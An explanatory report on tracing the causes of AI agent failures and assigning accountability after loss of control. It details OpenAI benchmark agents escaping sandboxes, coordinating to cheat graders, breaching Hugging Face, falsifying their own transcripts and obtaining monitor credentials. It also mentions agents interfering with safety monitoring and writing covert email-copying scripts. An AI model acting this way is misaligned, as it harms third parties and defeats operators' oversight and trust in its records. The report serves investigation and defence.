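# Attributing failures of highly capable AI systems and accountability after loss of control

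## What it means to find the cause after control is lost

Attributing a failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding its causes, from the system's actions back to the human decisions behind them. Engineers need to know the causes to prevent the failure from happening again. Regulators, courts and the people harmed need to know them to settle who must explain the failure and bear its consequences. Both tasks become harder when the system was following its own plan and its operators could not stop it in time.

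Suppose a hosting company uses an AI system for routine maintenance of other firms' databases, and one night the system deletes a bookkeeping firm's live customer database. Nobody told it to, no intruder had broken in, and the software did not crash. Asked why it happened, an engineer might say the system mistook the live database for an old copy. The system's developer might say its training favoured the quickest way of clearing a storage warning. The bookkeeping firm might say the hosting company should never have let the system delete anything. All three can be right because they answer different questions, and each answer needs different evidence and leads to a different fix.

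In October 2026, three US agencies created a category for this kind of conduct. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defines "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The definition excludes direction by either party as the explanation but leaves all other explanations open.

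### How a model is trained and comes to act

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn a text into a continuation of that text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages of development, of which two matter most for finding causes. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on an immense quantity of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

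The developers of a highly capable AI system choose the data, tasks and scores used to train it, and its behaviour emerges from all of them together. Nobody writes that behaviour down, so an investigator can't hope to find a faulty line, as they might in ordinary software.

A score also covers only what the scorer checks. Reward hacking is obtaining a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend, as when a model alters a test so that its broken program passes. Misalignment is broader. It is a model's disposition to pursue ends, or use means, that its developers did not want. One episode of reward hacking may reveal more about a badly written task than about the model, and misalignment can arise even when the scoring contains no error. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training.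 When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The agent had scored well in training even though it had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin.

An agent is a language model that is given a goal and tools, and that chooses and carries out its own steps. The model receives the goal and writes a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The software around the model, usually called scaffolding, performs the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it. The weights normally stay fixed during a run, so each action is explained partly by what training put into the weights and partly by the model's input at the time.

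The transcript of such a run records the agent's actions, the results returned and, if the operator kept it, the agent's reasoning. Many models write out this reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer, so it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators therefore have to check it against other evidence.

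### The levels at which to look for a cause

**The system that acted.** A dozen agents, an old clean-up script and several employees may all use one shared account at the hosting company, so the database log shows only that the account issued a deletion. Attribution at this level means tying the deletion to one run of one agent, on a known version of a model, and ruling out everything else that used the account. It also means separating the model from the software around it. If the agent had asked to delete the test copy and a faulty tool had cut off the end of the name, the model's behavior would need no explanation.

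Suppose an agent deleted a live database at step 52 of a sixty-step run. At step 19, it had opened a settings file listing two databases and noted the live one as a leftover copy. Every later step made sense if that note was true. Step 19 is therefore the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. An investigator who looks only at step 52 will recommend blocking deletions, which would have saved the data but left the agent mistaken about the system it maintains.

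**Motive and circumstances.** The agent could have written that note for different reasons. The settings file may have carried an outdated label that the agent took at face value. The instruction may have been "clear whatever is causing the storage warning", which the agent took as permission to remove anything large. More worryingly, earlier reasoning in the transcript might show that the agent had noticed live traffic to the database and called it a copy anyway, because deleting it would clear the warning. The act is the same in each case, but how the agent is likely to behave next time depends on which explanation is correct.

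A counterfactual test, which reruns a situation with one factor changed to see whether the outcome changes, can help distinguish between these explanations. If investigators correct the label and the agent does not delete the database, the first explanation becomes more likely. If the agent still deletes it, the label did not matter much.

"Motive" here means the aim or disposition that best predicts what an agent does as its circumstances change. Using the term does not imply that the agent has an inner life. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan take the same position when they sort an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, all of which they treat as visible flaws in behaviour. Motive can remain unclear after the facts of the act are settled. The Lithuanian news site tv3.lt reported in *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* that, after two incidents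 in October 2026, OpenAI knew which of its agents had interfered with safety monitoring but could not tell whether they had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid oversight.

One possible cause is the maintenance agent's training. Its developer might have trained it on thousands of practice systems, with an automatic check for whether the storage warning had gone. If none of those systems held data that anyone needed, deletion was fast and never lowered the model's score. That would plausibly explain the agent's behavior, and the developer could test the explanation by training another version with a better check.

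Findings at this level can stay uncertain even when a company has full access to its own model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes, each beneficial by itself, may have combined to produce the fault. A November 2026 disclosure concerned an OpenAI agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company suspected a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in their inputs, but was "uncertain".

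Human decisions also contributed to the failure. Someone at the developer chose the automatic check. Someone at the hosting company gave the agent permission to delete, although it needed only permission to read for most of its work. A manager removed the confirmation step because customers complained about the interruptions, and the bookkeeping firm had let its backups lapse. Ezell and colleagues count design and development choices among their "system factors", alongside the technical features those choices produce. That grouping works well enough for preventing incidents, but for accountability it helps to separate the people from the technical features, since only people and organisations can answer questions or pay compensation.

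Few investigators can work at every level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider holds the weights and training data and traces the steering, with high confidence, to poisoned training examples. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and can reconstruct the sequence of events with medium confidence. A regulator sees only inputs and outputs, so it can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. The findings differ because the three parties have different levels of access, and the injured party usually starts with the least.

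### Causes, blame and liability

A contributing cause is a factor without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe. The lapsed backups contributed to the bookkeeping firm's loss, although they had no influence on the agent. A root cause is one whose removal would prevent recurrence, as distinct from the last event before the harm. The root cause therefore depends on which recurrence investigators want to prevent. Restoring the confirmation step may prevent another deletion at this hosting company, but it does not protect other companies that use the same model. For them, the root cause lies in training. Investigators who name "the" root cause without specifying which recurrence they mean have often stopped at the level their sponsor controls.

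Blame is a judgement that a person should have acted differently, given what they knew and could do. Causing harm is not enough to deserve it. If the engineer who granted the permission followed the developer's installation guide exactly, the engineer contributed to the harm but is hardly to blame for it. A colleague who slept through the alarm may deserve blame even if the deletion had finished before the alarm sounded.

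Responsibility, accountability and liability are also easily confused. Responsibility comes with a role or a decision: the head of operations is responsible for which permissions agents receive. Accountability is the obligation to explain a failure and bear its consequences, so the hosting company is accountable to its customer whether or not the head of operations did anything wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. The hosting company can be liable without being to blame, for instance if it promised in its contract to compensate the customer for any loss of data. A party that is clearly to blame may still not be liable if no law covers its conduct or the injured party cannot prove that the conduct caused the harm.

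### Control lost for a time and control lost for good

Here, loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The loss may be temporary or irrecoverable. If the hosting company had caught the maintenance agent at step 20 and halted it, this would have been an ordinary error. It would have been a loss of control if the agent had kept deleting customers' records while the staff tried and failed to revoke its access, even if they had regained control by morning.

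Others define loss of control differently, and an interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from open sources, called the concept "poorly defined to date". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is much broader, covering people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a real counterpart of the invented case, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That event meets the European definition but not the one in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required "no clear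 path to regaining control", because regaining control was simple.

The broad definition is more useful for attribution because the recoverable cases are the ones that leave evidence. Its cases still need grading, and Stix and colleagues grade them by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop both the system and the harm it has started). They call events "deviation" if they fall below a threshold of roughly $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

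Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. By morning the hosting company has regained control of its agent, but the bookkeeping firm's records are gone for good. Harm can therefore be irrecoverable even when control is recovered, and only an irrecoverable loss of control takes away the means of investigating.

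The levels of cause fit some losses of control better than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control and scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine it. If a society gradually comes to depend on AI systems until it cannot do without them, there may be no single run or decisive step to examine, and human decisions will explain nearly all of the loss.

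After a temporary loss of control, investigators usually still have the records and the power to act on what they find. They can preserve transcripts, question staff, rerun the model and change its training or permissions. OpenAI and outside researchers could do much of this after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. After an irrecoverable loss, investigators may have neither the records nor the power to act. The system may have altered the logs or may control the machines that hold them, and a correct diagnosis is of little use to people who can no longer retrain the model or switch it off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accordingly plans containment and recovery only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly, and relies entirely on prevention for cases where it is impossible.

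Lessons from recoverable failures may not apply to irrecoverable ones. Every case with intact records comes from a system whose operators regained control, so the sample leans towards systems that were less able, or less inclined, to resist. Knowledge of irrecoverable failures comes from scenarios, few of which are detailed. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate the damage. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that there was not enough evidence to determine whether, or how, the capabilities and tendencies of existing systems would scale up to loss of control in their severe sense of the term. The July breach has since made some of their reassurance about current systems out of date, but it does not settle the question of scaling, because OpenAI regained control.

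The causes may also differ in kind. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss, which ends once people break the interactions that drive it, from adversarial loss, in which the system adapts to the response and works against it. Correcting a label fixes the problem if the agent misread it, but an agent that was hiding its aim might behave perfectly in the rerun and delete the database next month. According to Bengio and colleagues, models already recognise many tests as tests, so a counterfactual test is informative only to the extent that the agent behaves in the rerun as it did during the incident.

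*Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree, varying in severity and duration. If that is right, small failures are early, milder cases of the same problem and can probably teach us something about later ones. But even if failures become more severe gradually, investigators can lose their records and their power to intervene quite suddenly.

Findings about human decisions seem most likely to apply to later systems. Stix and colleagues concentrate on where people deploy a system, what tools it can reach and what they permit it to do, because too little is known about how capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. If the hosting company learns that a maintenance agent never needed permission to delete live data, it can withdraw the permission before it knows whether the agent misread a label or ignored it. This also protects the next customer, as long as the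 next agent cannot restore the permission itself.

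## Tracing the act to a system and testing its records

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, is probably the best-documented case of investigators tracing an attack to the AI system that carried it out. Investigators needed evidence from two companies to identify the system, and the records of what each agent did have gaps and some false entries.

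### The breach and its identification

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access.

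On 8 July some agents reached the public internet anyway, and others began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied their software packages. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The main message board started at about 23:00 UTC, and within three hours 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They used many of these to share ways to cheat on the benchmark, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

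On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. By the afternoon about 700 agents had joined, and some were running their own commands on the platform's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The rest continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

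Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without saying who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined which language model drove the agents, or even whether it was a hosted model or one that anybody can download. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

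On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research servers. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes this intrusion as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. While tracing the activity on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files in an account on an outside storage platform and told Hugging Face. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

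Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its evidence. These matches linked the two investigations, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were involved.

The credentials were the weakest of these links. Some of them had been exposed on the internet, so unrelated intruders could have picked them up, and OpenAI took the match to show only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name pointed directly to OpenAI, and the storage account showed that both companies were looking at the same staging area, which makes coincidence hard to believe. But this evidence led only as far as OpenAI's servers. A human intruder who had taken over the package server could have left the same traces. To rule that out,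 investigators needed the transcripts, which showed what individual agents had done.

The identification also depended partly on luck. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about a later break-in, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the identification would probably not have happened until Hugging Face followed up the server name.

### Slower and weaker identifications

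OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and kept evidence that could be compared with OpenAI's. The Australian government, however, learned only in September 2026 that a portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. An organisation that learns of an intrusion months later may have already overwritten the relevant logs, and it then depends on the operator's account of what happened.

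The identification in the RubyGems case is weaker. Someone attacked RubyGems, the public package library for the Ruby programming language, in May 2026, and outside researchers linked the attack to OpenAI agents. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, neither confirms nor disputes the link. It describes a separate incident on 13 July, in which the agents deployed a malicious Ruby package against OpenAI's own package server.

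The report also shows that some of OpenAI's agents could reach the internet in May. That makes the researchers' link possible, but confirming it would take traces at the victim that match particular runs in the operator's records, as in the Hugging Face case. The report does not mention the Medicare portal, so it cannot corroborate that case either.

### How complete the records are

The finding that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face did not show what each agent had done. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' raw chains of thought, and from a copy of the message board. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

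Wijk and colleagues checked how complete the transcripts were by comparing them with the board. They drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. It traced six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and it failed on one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because transcripts broke off early, or because an agent's container (its temporary workspace) had reset and erased recent entries.

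The same kind of test had shown that the earlier evidence was incomplete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues sampled 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which selected the two models' ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July whose transcripts mentioned the board. The investigators learned only on this visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, so their report would have missed this if the work had ended after two visits.

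The 90% figure does not account for any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and more transcripts of the same kind would not fix this. The messages were sampled from the board, and transcripts were selected for the main set by whether they mentioned it. Agents also communicated through other parts of the package server and through outside services, although Wijk and colleagues' scans suggested that this was a small minority of the relevant traffic.

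The copy of the board may be incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the package server and could fairly easily have deleted or rewritten messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to do so but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the copy, but they had no transcripts from the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July.

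The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which investigators need to match an agent's actions to a victim's logs. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to put the stages of the attack in order, but they might not be accurate enough to decide which of two agents made a particular discovery first.

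Hugging Face's own reconstruction provides an outside check on the chronology. The company recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 of them on 11 July, far more than on any other day. Traffic on the message board peaked the same day. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's transcripts to produce its count, so the agreement supports the overall chronology, but it is little evidence that any single entry is accurate.

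### False entries in the transcripts

Investigators can allow for missing entries more easily than for false ones. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered tool records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%.

Some agents learned to interfere between a tool request and its result, so that the transcript showed a command that never ran or a result that the command did not produce. In one test, the transcript shows an agent asking for the word "REAL" and getting back "SPOOFTEST". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments like this one. In their reasoning, the agents connected these experiments to an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, although the investigators believed OpenAI was not using one. The count of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started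 the board.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, appears to contradict this. It states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log entry after the system had stored it. Wijk and colleagues found no case of that either. Many agents tried, but they could edit only local copies, which had no effect on the real transcripts. The alterations that worked changed the result before it reached the log, so the log accurately recorded a false result.

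If OpenAI means that its graders and monitors would have seen a true account of what the agents did, the statements are much harder to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues report false outputs in the actual transcripts they received, and anyone monitoring those transcripts would have seen the same outputs. OpenAI could still be right if its monitors use another source, such as a record kept by the machine that executes the commands, but it does not specify in its report which logs it means. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so the question remains open. Someone reconstructing the breach would be safer assuming that a transcript shows what the agent requested and received, and that separate evidence is needed to establish what actually ran.

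The transcripts are still useful. An agent had to set up the alteration through actions that its own transcript recorded, so an investigator can often tell where a record stops being reliable. Wijk and colleagues also argue that these crude tests are far from tampering that leaves no trace, and that they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. That seems right for these agents in that week, but it is less reassuring for more capable ones. The argument also does little to rule out deletion. Some agents tried to trigger container resets that would have wiped recent entries. There is no sign that any succeeded by 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed if one had.

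### Analysis by a model that took part

Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents involved ran on Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

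Some of the problems this caused were ordinary errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, which nobody noticed for some time, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

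Deliberate deception is the more worrying possibility. Sol had just cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as out of bounds, and reading about that activity might have made it more inclined to cover for those agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies, but they are not confident they would have noticed them.

Some findings depend on Sol more than others. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched the credentials and the storage account before METR arrived, and the investigators read many of the board's messages themselves. The figure of 700 attackers comes from Sol's classifications, but an error of a hundred either way would not change the account of the breach. Findings that something rarely happened are the most at risk, because a reader that overlooked cases for any reason would produce the same result. One such finding is that agents very rarely reasoned about evading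 detection by humans. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records, which only follow-up work uncovered.

Investigators could reduce the risk by repeating the most important searches with another developer's model, and by planting known examples to see how many the AI finds. Wijk and colleagues judge that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

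### What each level of access allows

Specialists describe an investigator's access as white-box, grey-box or black-box. White-box access lets the investigator examine the model's weights and how it was trained. Grey-box access provides some internal records, such as transcripts, but not the model's inner workings. Black-box access lets the investigator see only the system's behaviour.

With only black-box access at first, Hugging Face could show that automated agents had carried out the intrusion, the order of their actions and what they took, but it could not identify the model or its operator. It later inferred their goal. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation and mentions the benchmark's reference solutions. This was largely right, but the transcripts suggest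 that most agents focused more on how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had grey-box access. They could tie a message to the run that produced it and read the reasoning recorded next to the action. They could not run counterfactual tests because they could not query the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. They also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not take it directly from the company's systems, and the jump in coverage from 30% to 90% shows how much can depend on what the operator hands over.

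Only OpenAI had white-box access, which it used to look for similar behaviour in the model's past training. Such a search can find causes that don't appear in any transcript. But OpenAI also had the most at stake in the answer, and METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover training.

Better preparation would make each of these levels more informative. Investigators could identify falsified entries by comparing them with a log of every command actually executed, kept where agents cannot reach it. Keeping the log out of reach is difficult. On 19 July, less than three hours after OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert, agents obtained credentials belonging to that tool, though OpenAI does not report that they used them. The log would be safer if another organisation held it, under credentials stored nowhere on the operator's network.

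Agent identifiers would help to tie actions to runs. On the message board, agents chose their own names and could post under anyone else's. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents introduced cryptographic signatures, and by the end of the day at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which run held it. An operator could establish that by issuing each run its own credential at the start and recording the assignment. If agents also had to present an identifier to outside services, Hugging Face might have known whom to call on 13 July. Identifiers work best for agents that are still behaving as intended, because an agent using stolen credentials appears under their owner's name.

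Preserved weights would allow investigators to question the model later. OpenAI locked down the internal research model's weights by 23 July and stopped all use of the model two days later. This protected the evidence, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could no longer query the model. A faithful rerun would also require the original inputs, tools and settings, which containment can destroy. On 20 July responders wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. This was sensible, but such steps erase evidence unless someone copies the disks first.

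### When no operator holds the records

If the same agents had been running from copied weights on rented or hijacked computers, there would have been no alert at OpenAI, no transcripts and no OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence. Investigators would have had Hugging Face's logs, the outside storage account and the public services the agents routed their traffic through. The storage account belonged to an uninvolved user whose credentials had leaked, so tracing its owner would have led to another victim.

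The companies in between would still have records. A cloud provider knows which account rented a machine and how the customer paid, and a storage platform can often tell where an upload came from. Running hundreds of agents on a large model takes a lot of computing power, which someone has to buy or steal, so its providers would probably be the best lead. Their records might identify whoever started the agents, but if the agents had obtained the machines themselves, the records might lead only to another stolen account.

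The agents' behaviour could suggest which model they were using. Investigators might compare recovered messages and code with the output of known models, and they could run a suspected model themselves if it was downloadable. A close match would point to a family of models, which may have thousands of users. Even that inference can fail when agents reuse each other's tools. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator rights. An outside investigator who saw the same tools in both break-ins could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the same model was responsible.

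## Finding the decisive step in a long run

Even with transcripts they can trust, investigators have to find the decisive step among possibly hundreds of actions, several of them mistaken. Researchers call this failure attribution and increasingly use language models to do it.

### A definition and its first test

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) formally defines the decisive step of a failed run in which exactly one agent acts at each step. An agent's mistake is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed, with everything before it kept the same and later actions allowed to change in response. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the decisive step is the step where the earliest one occurs.

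This definition is somewhat ambiguous, because Zhang and colleagues say the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that every later action goes right, correcting the first mistake will nearly always rescue the run, even if that mistake was harmless. If the same agent instead continues on its own, it may go wrong again, and then only a later correction will help.

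*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the decisive step under this definition is the failed check. Two careful investigators who use different definitions can therefore name different steps even if they agree on everything that happened.

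Zhang and colleagues tested language models on Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, whose runs lasted at most ten steps. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system with runs of up to 130 steps. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

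The best method for finding the responsible agent named the right one 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the decisive step, which it named correctly 14.2% of the time. Both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On the short runs, GPT-4o named the right step about 13% of the time when shown the whole transcript at once, while random guessing would have scored 19%. On the longest runs, every method scored close to zero. The answers were more useful for narrowing a search, since the whole-transcript method came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of Magentic-One's failures.

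### What the 2026 scores measure

Newer models do much better on the same data, but even the best miss the labelled step in about half of the short runs and more than half of the long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracies of up to 52% on the short runs, with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39% on the long ones, with Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages imply test sets of about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the higher-scoring of two models on the long runs may be ahead by a single answer.

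A method that reliably finds the decisive step when errors are inserted deliberately can do much worse on natural failures. Who&When Pro, a much larger dataset, contains 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators made them by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, so the decisive step is known from the start. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording, and it picked the right one in 90.9% of the 6,257 text-only failures. The same method scored 27.1% when trained and tested on natural failures from TraceElephant, a dataset built by Chen and colleagues.

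The gap probably arises because inserted errors leave recognisable traces in phrasing or structure that ordinary mistakes lack. RecordRoute compares words and fragments of words, yet it still scored 86.8% on Who&When Pro after Duan and colleagues masked the content words. The method also generalised poorly. On types of agent software not seen in training, it found the decisive step in 49.0% of runs, while always naming the last step scored 49.4%.

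That rule does even better on the data examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), where it was right 67% to 96% of the time without using the content of the transcripts. On failures whose decisive step Naagarajan and Streif could confirm by replaying the run, it did little better than chance. The rule's accuracy depends on how people wrote the labels, and on TraceElephant it is only 2%. A published accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with that of the best rule that ignores the content.

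Naagarajan and Streif also checked how often a decisive step exists, and could verify one in only 66 of their 596 failed customer-service runs. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent gave up while success was still possible. The deletion of a live database is more likely to have a decisive step because it is a harmful action, but an incident in which agents failed to raise an alarm might not have one.

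Chen and colleagues found that incomplete records explain some of the errors. With complete transcripts, including everything each agent had received, a language model that could search the record identified the right agent in 65.9% of TraceElephant's failures and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell to 17%. Letting the investigating model rerun parts of the task raised it to 33.3%. In these tests, the investigating model was given the correct answer to the original task. Human annotators also had trouble identifying the step, with initial agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

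### Testing a step by rerunning the agent

Most of these scores measure agreement with a reader's judgement, and the reader may be wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They propose a counterfactual test that restarts the run from a restored point partway through and changes only what the agent sees.

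Agents behave partly at random. A model normally draws each word from a range of likely ones, so the same agent can act differently from the same starting point. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even when their settings should prevent it, because of rounding and the way servers group requests. The answer to "would the harm have happened without this step?" is therefore a probability. If a single rerun with the step changed avoids the harm, that may only show that the agent was unlucky the first time.

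For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failures by agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A second model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. Canale and Soulis restored the state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, then measured the replacement's effect by subtracting the placebo success rate from the replacement success rate.

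Replaying the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, even though this fixed nothing. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, improved on its placebo by 51.3 percentage points, but the results did not reliably distinguish the performance of the 13 models tested. There were five failures that no model repaired. Small errors in choosing the step could also lower the success rate. In one run, most models chose to rewrite an email at step 43, which usually worked. One model instead changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the success rate from three in five to zero.

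Methods without a placebo can easily find causes that aren't there. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if any one of several proposed replacements makes the run succeed. If every run had a 27.7% chance of recovering unaided, at least one of three useless replacements would still be followed by success in 62% of cases.

Even a genuine repair may not identify the cause. Blocking the deletion at step 52 would count as a repair, although the mistake was at step 19. Canale and Soulis accept this limit and credit a model for finding an effective intervention, whether or not it corrects the original error.

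Randomness also makes steps hard to compare. If investigators restart the agent at step 5, it makes all its later decisions again, including the one at step 19. It may then avoid the mistaken note by chance, which makes step 5 look important even if nothing important happened there. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still measurably changes the outcome. This method worked on artificial examples with known answers, but Shah had not validated it on real failures.

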